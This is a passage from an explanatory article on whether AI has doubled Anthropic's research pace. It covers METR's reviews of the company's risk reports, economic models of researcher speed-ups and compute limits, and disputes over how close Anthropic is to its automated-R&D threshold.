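Five of the 16 participants initially gave higher answers, and Anthropic messaged them to clarify. It then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. But one participant had never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think that the messages put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them.

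METR also objected to the argument itself, because AI could greatly speed up progress without automating everything, for example by doing all the engineering and analysis while people chose the direction. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it let METR publish without redactions.

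### What eight times the code implies

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued in July 2026 that the code figures still imply that AI has more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done. Others at METR disagree.

Kwa uses a production function, a formula that economists use to relate inputs to output. Let C be the code a researcher produces, N everything else the researcher does, such as planning experiments, and β the share of time that went on coding before AI. Research output Y is then

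Y = C^β · N^(1 − β)

Kwa sets β at one half and assumes that AI doesn't speed up the other work at all. If C rises eightfold and N stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

This formula assumes a particular answer to how well extra code can substitute for other work, so Kwa also tries different answers.

| How well code substitutes for other work | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in research output |
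| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poorly | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| As in the formula above | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Well | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend most of the time they save on other work, so they must be coding 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code in a third of the time. If it is a good substitute, they code for most of the day, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The final column barely changes between the two cases. This is partly luck, because the estimate is least sensitive to this assumption when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure was eight.

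Other assumptions matter more. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI-written code may also be longer. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by Kwa's rough central estimate of 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much code, which lowers the estimated increase in research output to between 1.8 and 2.1 times.

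Kwa doubts that length explains most of the increase. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times in the second quarter of 2026, even though AI was already writing most of the code at the start. Kwa's central estimate is that researchers produce about 2.5 times as much as before.

The model also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that helps research most. METR's first trial gives some reason to doubt this, since the developers who took part kept choosing tools that slowed them down. Kwa accepts that people may write code because it has become fun, or build things they would never have bothered to build by hand. Under a repost of Kwa's note, one reader objected that making code easier to write lets people test more product ideas without finding good ones more often.

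### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even a correct figure for researchers wouldn't show whether progress had doubled, because research also needs computing power. Suppose an experiment takes five days to program and five days to run. If AI makes the programming ten times as fast, the experiment takes five and a half days instead of ten. The researcher can truthfully report a tenfold gain in programming, but experiments finish only 1.8 times as fast.

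Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed-up in research is the gain in researchers' speed to the power of 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computing power to the power of 0.45. If computing power stays constant, Kwa's estimate of a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' speed implies that research speeds up by a factor of about 1.8. Kwa uses this result to reconcile the estimate with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short" of doubling the company's progress.

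The March survey is harder to reconcile with that statement. Under the same formula, a fourfold gain becomes a speed-up of 2.1, just over the threshold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that by October, Anthropic's staff said in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Under the formula, that is almost four times the old pace.

Cotra, who also works at METR, uses a different model and gets a much lower result. AI systems improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, so to double overall progress through research alone, researchers must find other improvements about two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power contribute equally to finding them, the required speedup is squared, and researchers must work four to nine times as fast. As the easy discoveries run out, they must work perhaps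 ten times as fast. In Cotra's model, a 12-fold gain in researchers' speed therefore fits with roughly doubling progress.

The same staff estimate can imply roughly two or four times the old pace, depending on the model. Surveys are therefore a poor basis for deciding whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of exactly twice the old pace, even if every employee answers accurately.

### What METR found inside the company

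METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used more direct evidence. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team saw test results for unreleased Anthropic models but did not try the models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

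The main public evidence is an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Scores on Anthropic's version rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which may make the later rise look larger.

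The index may also miss some abilities that matter for research. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that an unreleased model called Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, or about a month of progress. On a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher said the biggest of these was probably hiring. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times its earlier level. Anthropic's policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling, so falling short of a doubling from AI alone does not necessarily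 put the company below its threshold.

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the removed details could help its competitors move faster, which is a plausible concern. But according to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers now have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

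Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at released models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate of progress had not changed. The newest internal models make that argument much harder to defend. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

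### Just under two

In its August risk report, which covered events up to 15 July, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident than before that it remained below the threshold.

METR also read the private version, which was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had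 already crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic has said that its code count and March survey overstated the acceleration, while METR judged that the August report understated it. Both errors could have happened without dishonesty. Employees who estimate their own gains may think first of the tasks that AI transformed. A company that compares an uncertain estimate with a fixed threshold can truthfully report "not yet" when the estimate is 1.97, but readers can't tell whether it was 1.97 or 1.2. Publishing the estimate and its range would have avoided this problem.

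In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it.

Under the policy, an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one, so Anthropic can meet the threshold before its results clearly show a doubling. Outsiders will find an expectation harder to check than a measurement, but a company that waited for a clear doubling in its own trend might build several more models before it was sure.
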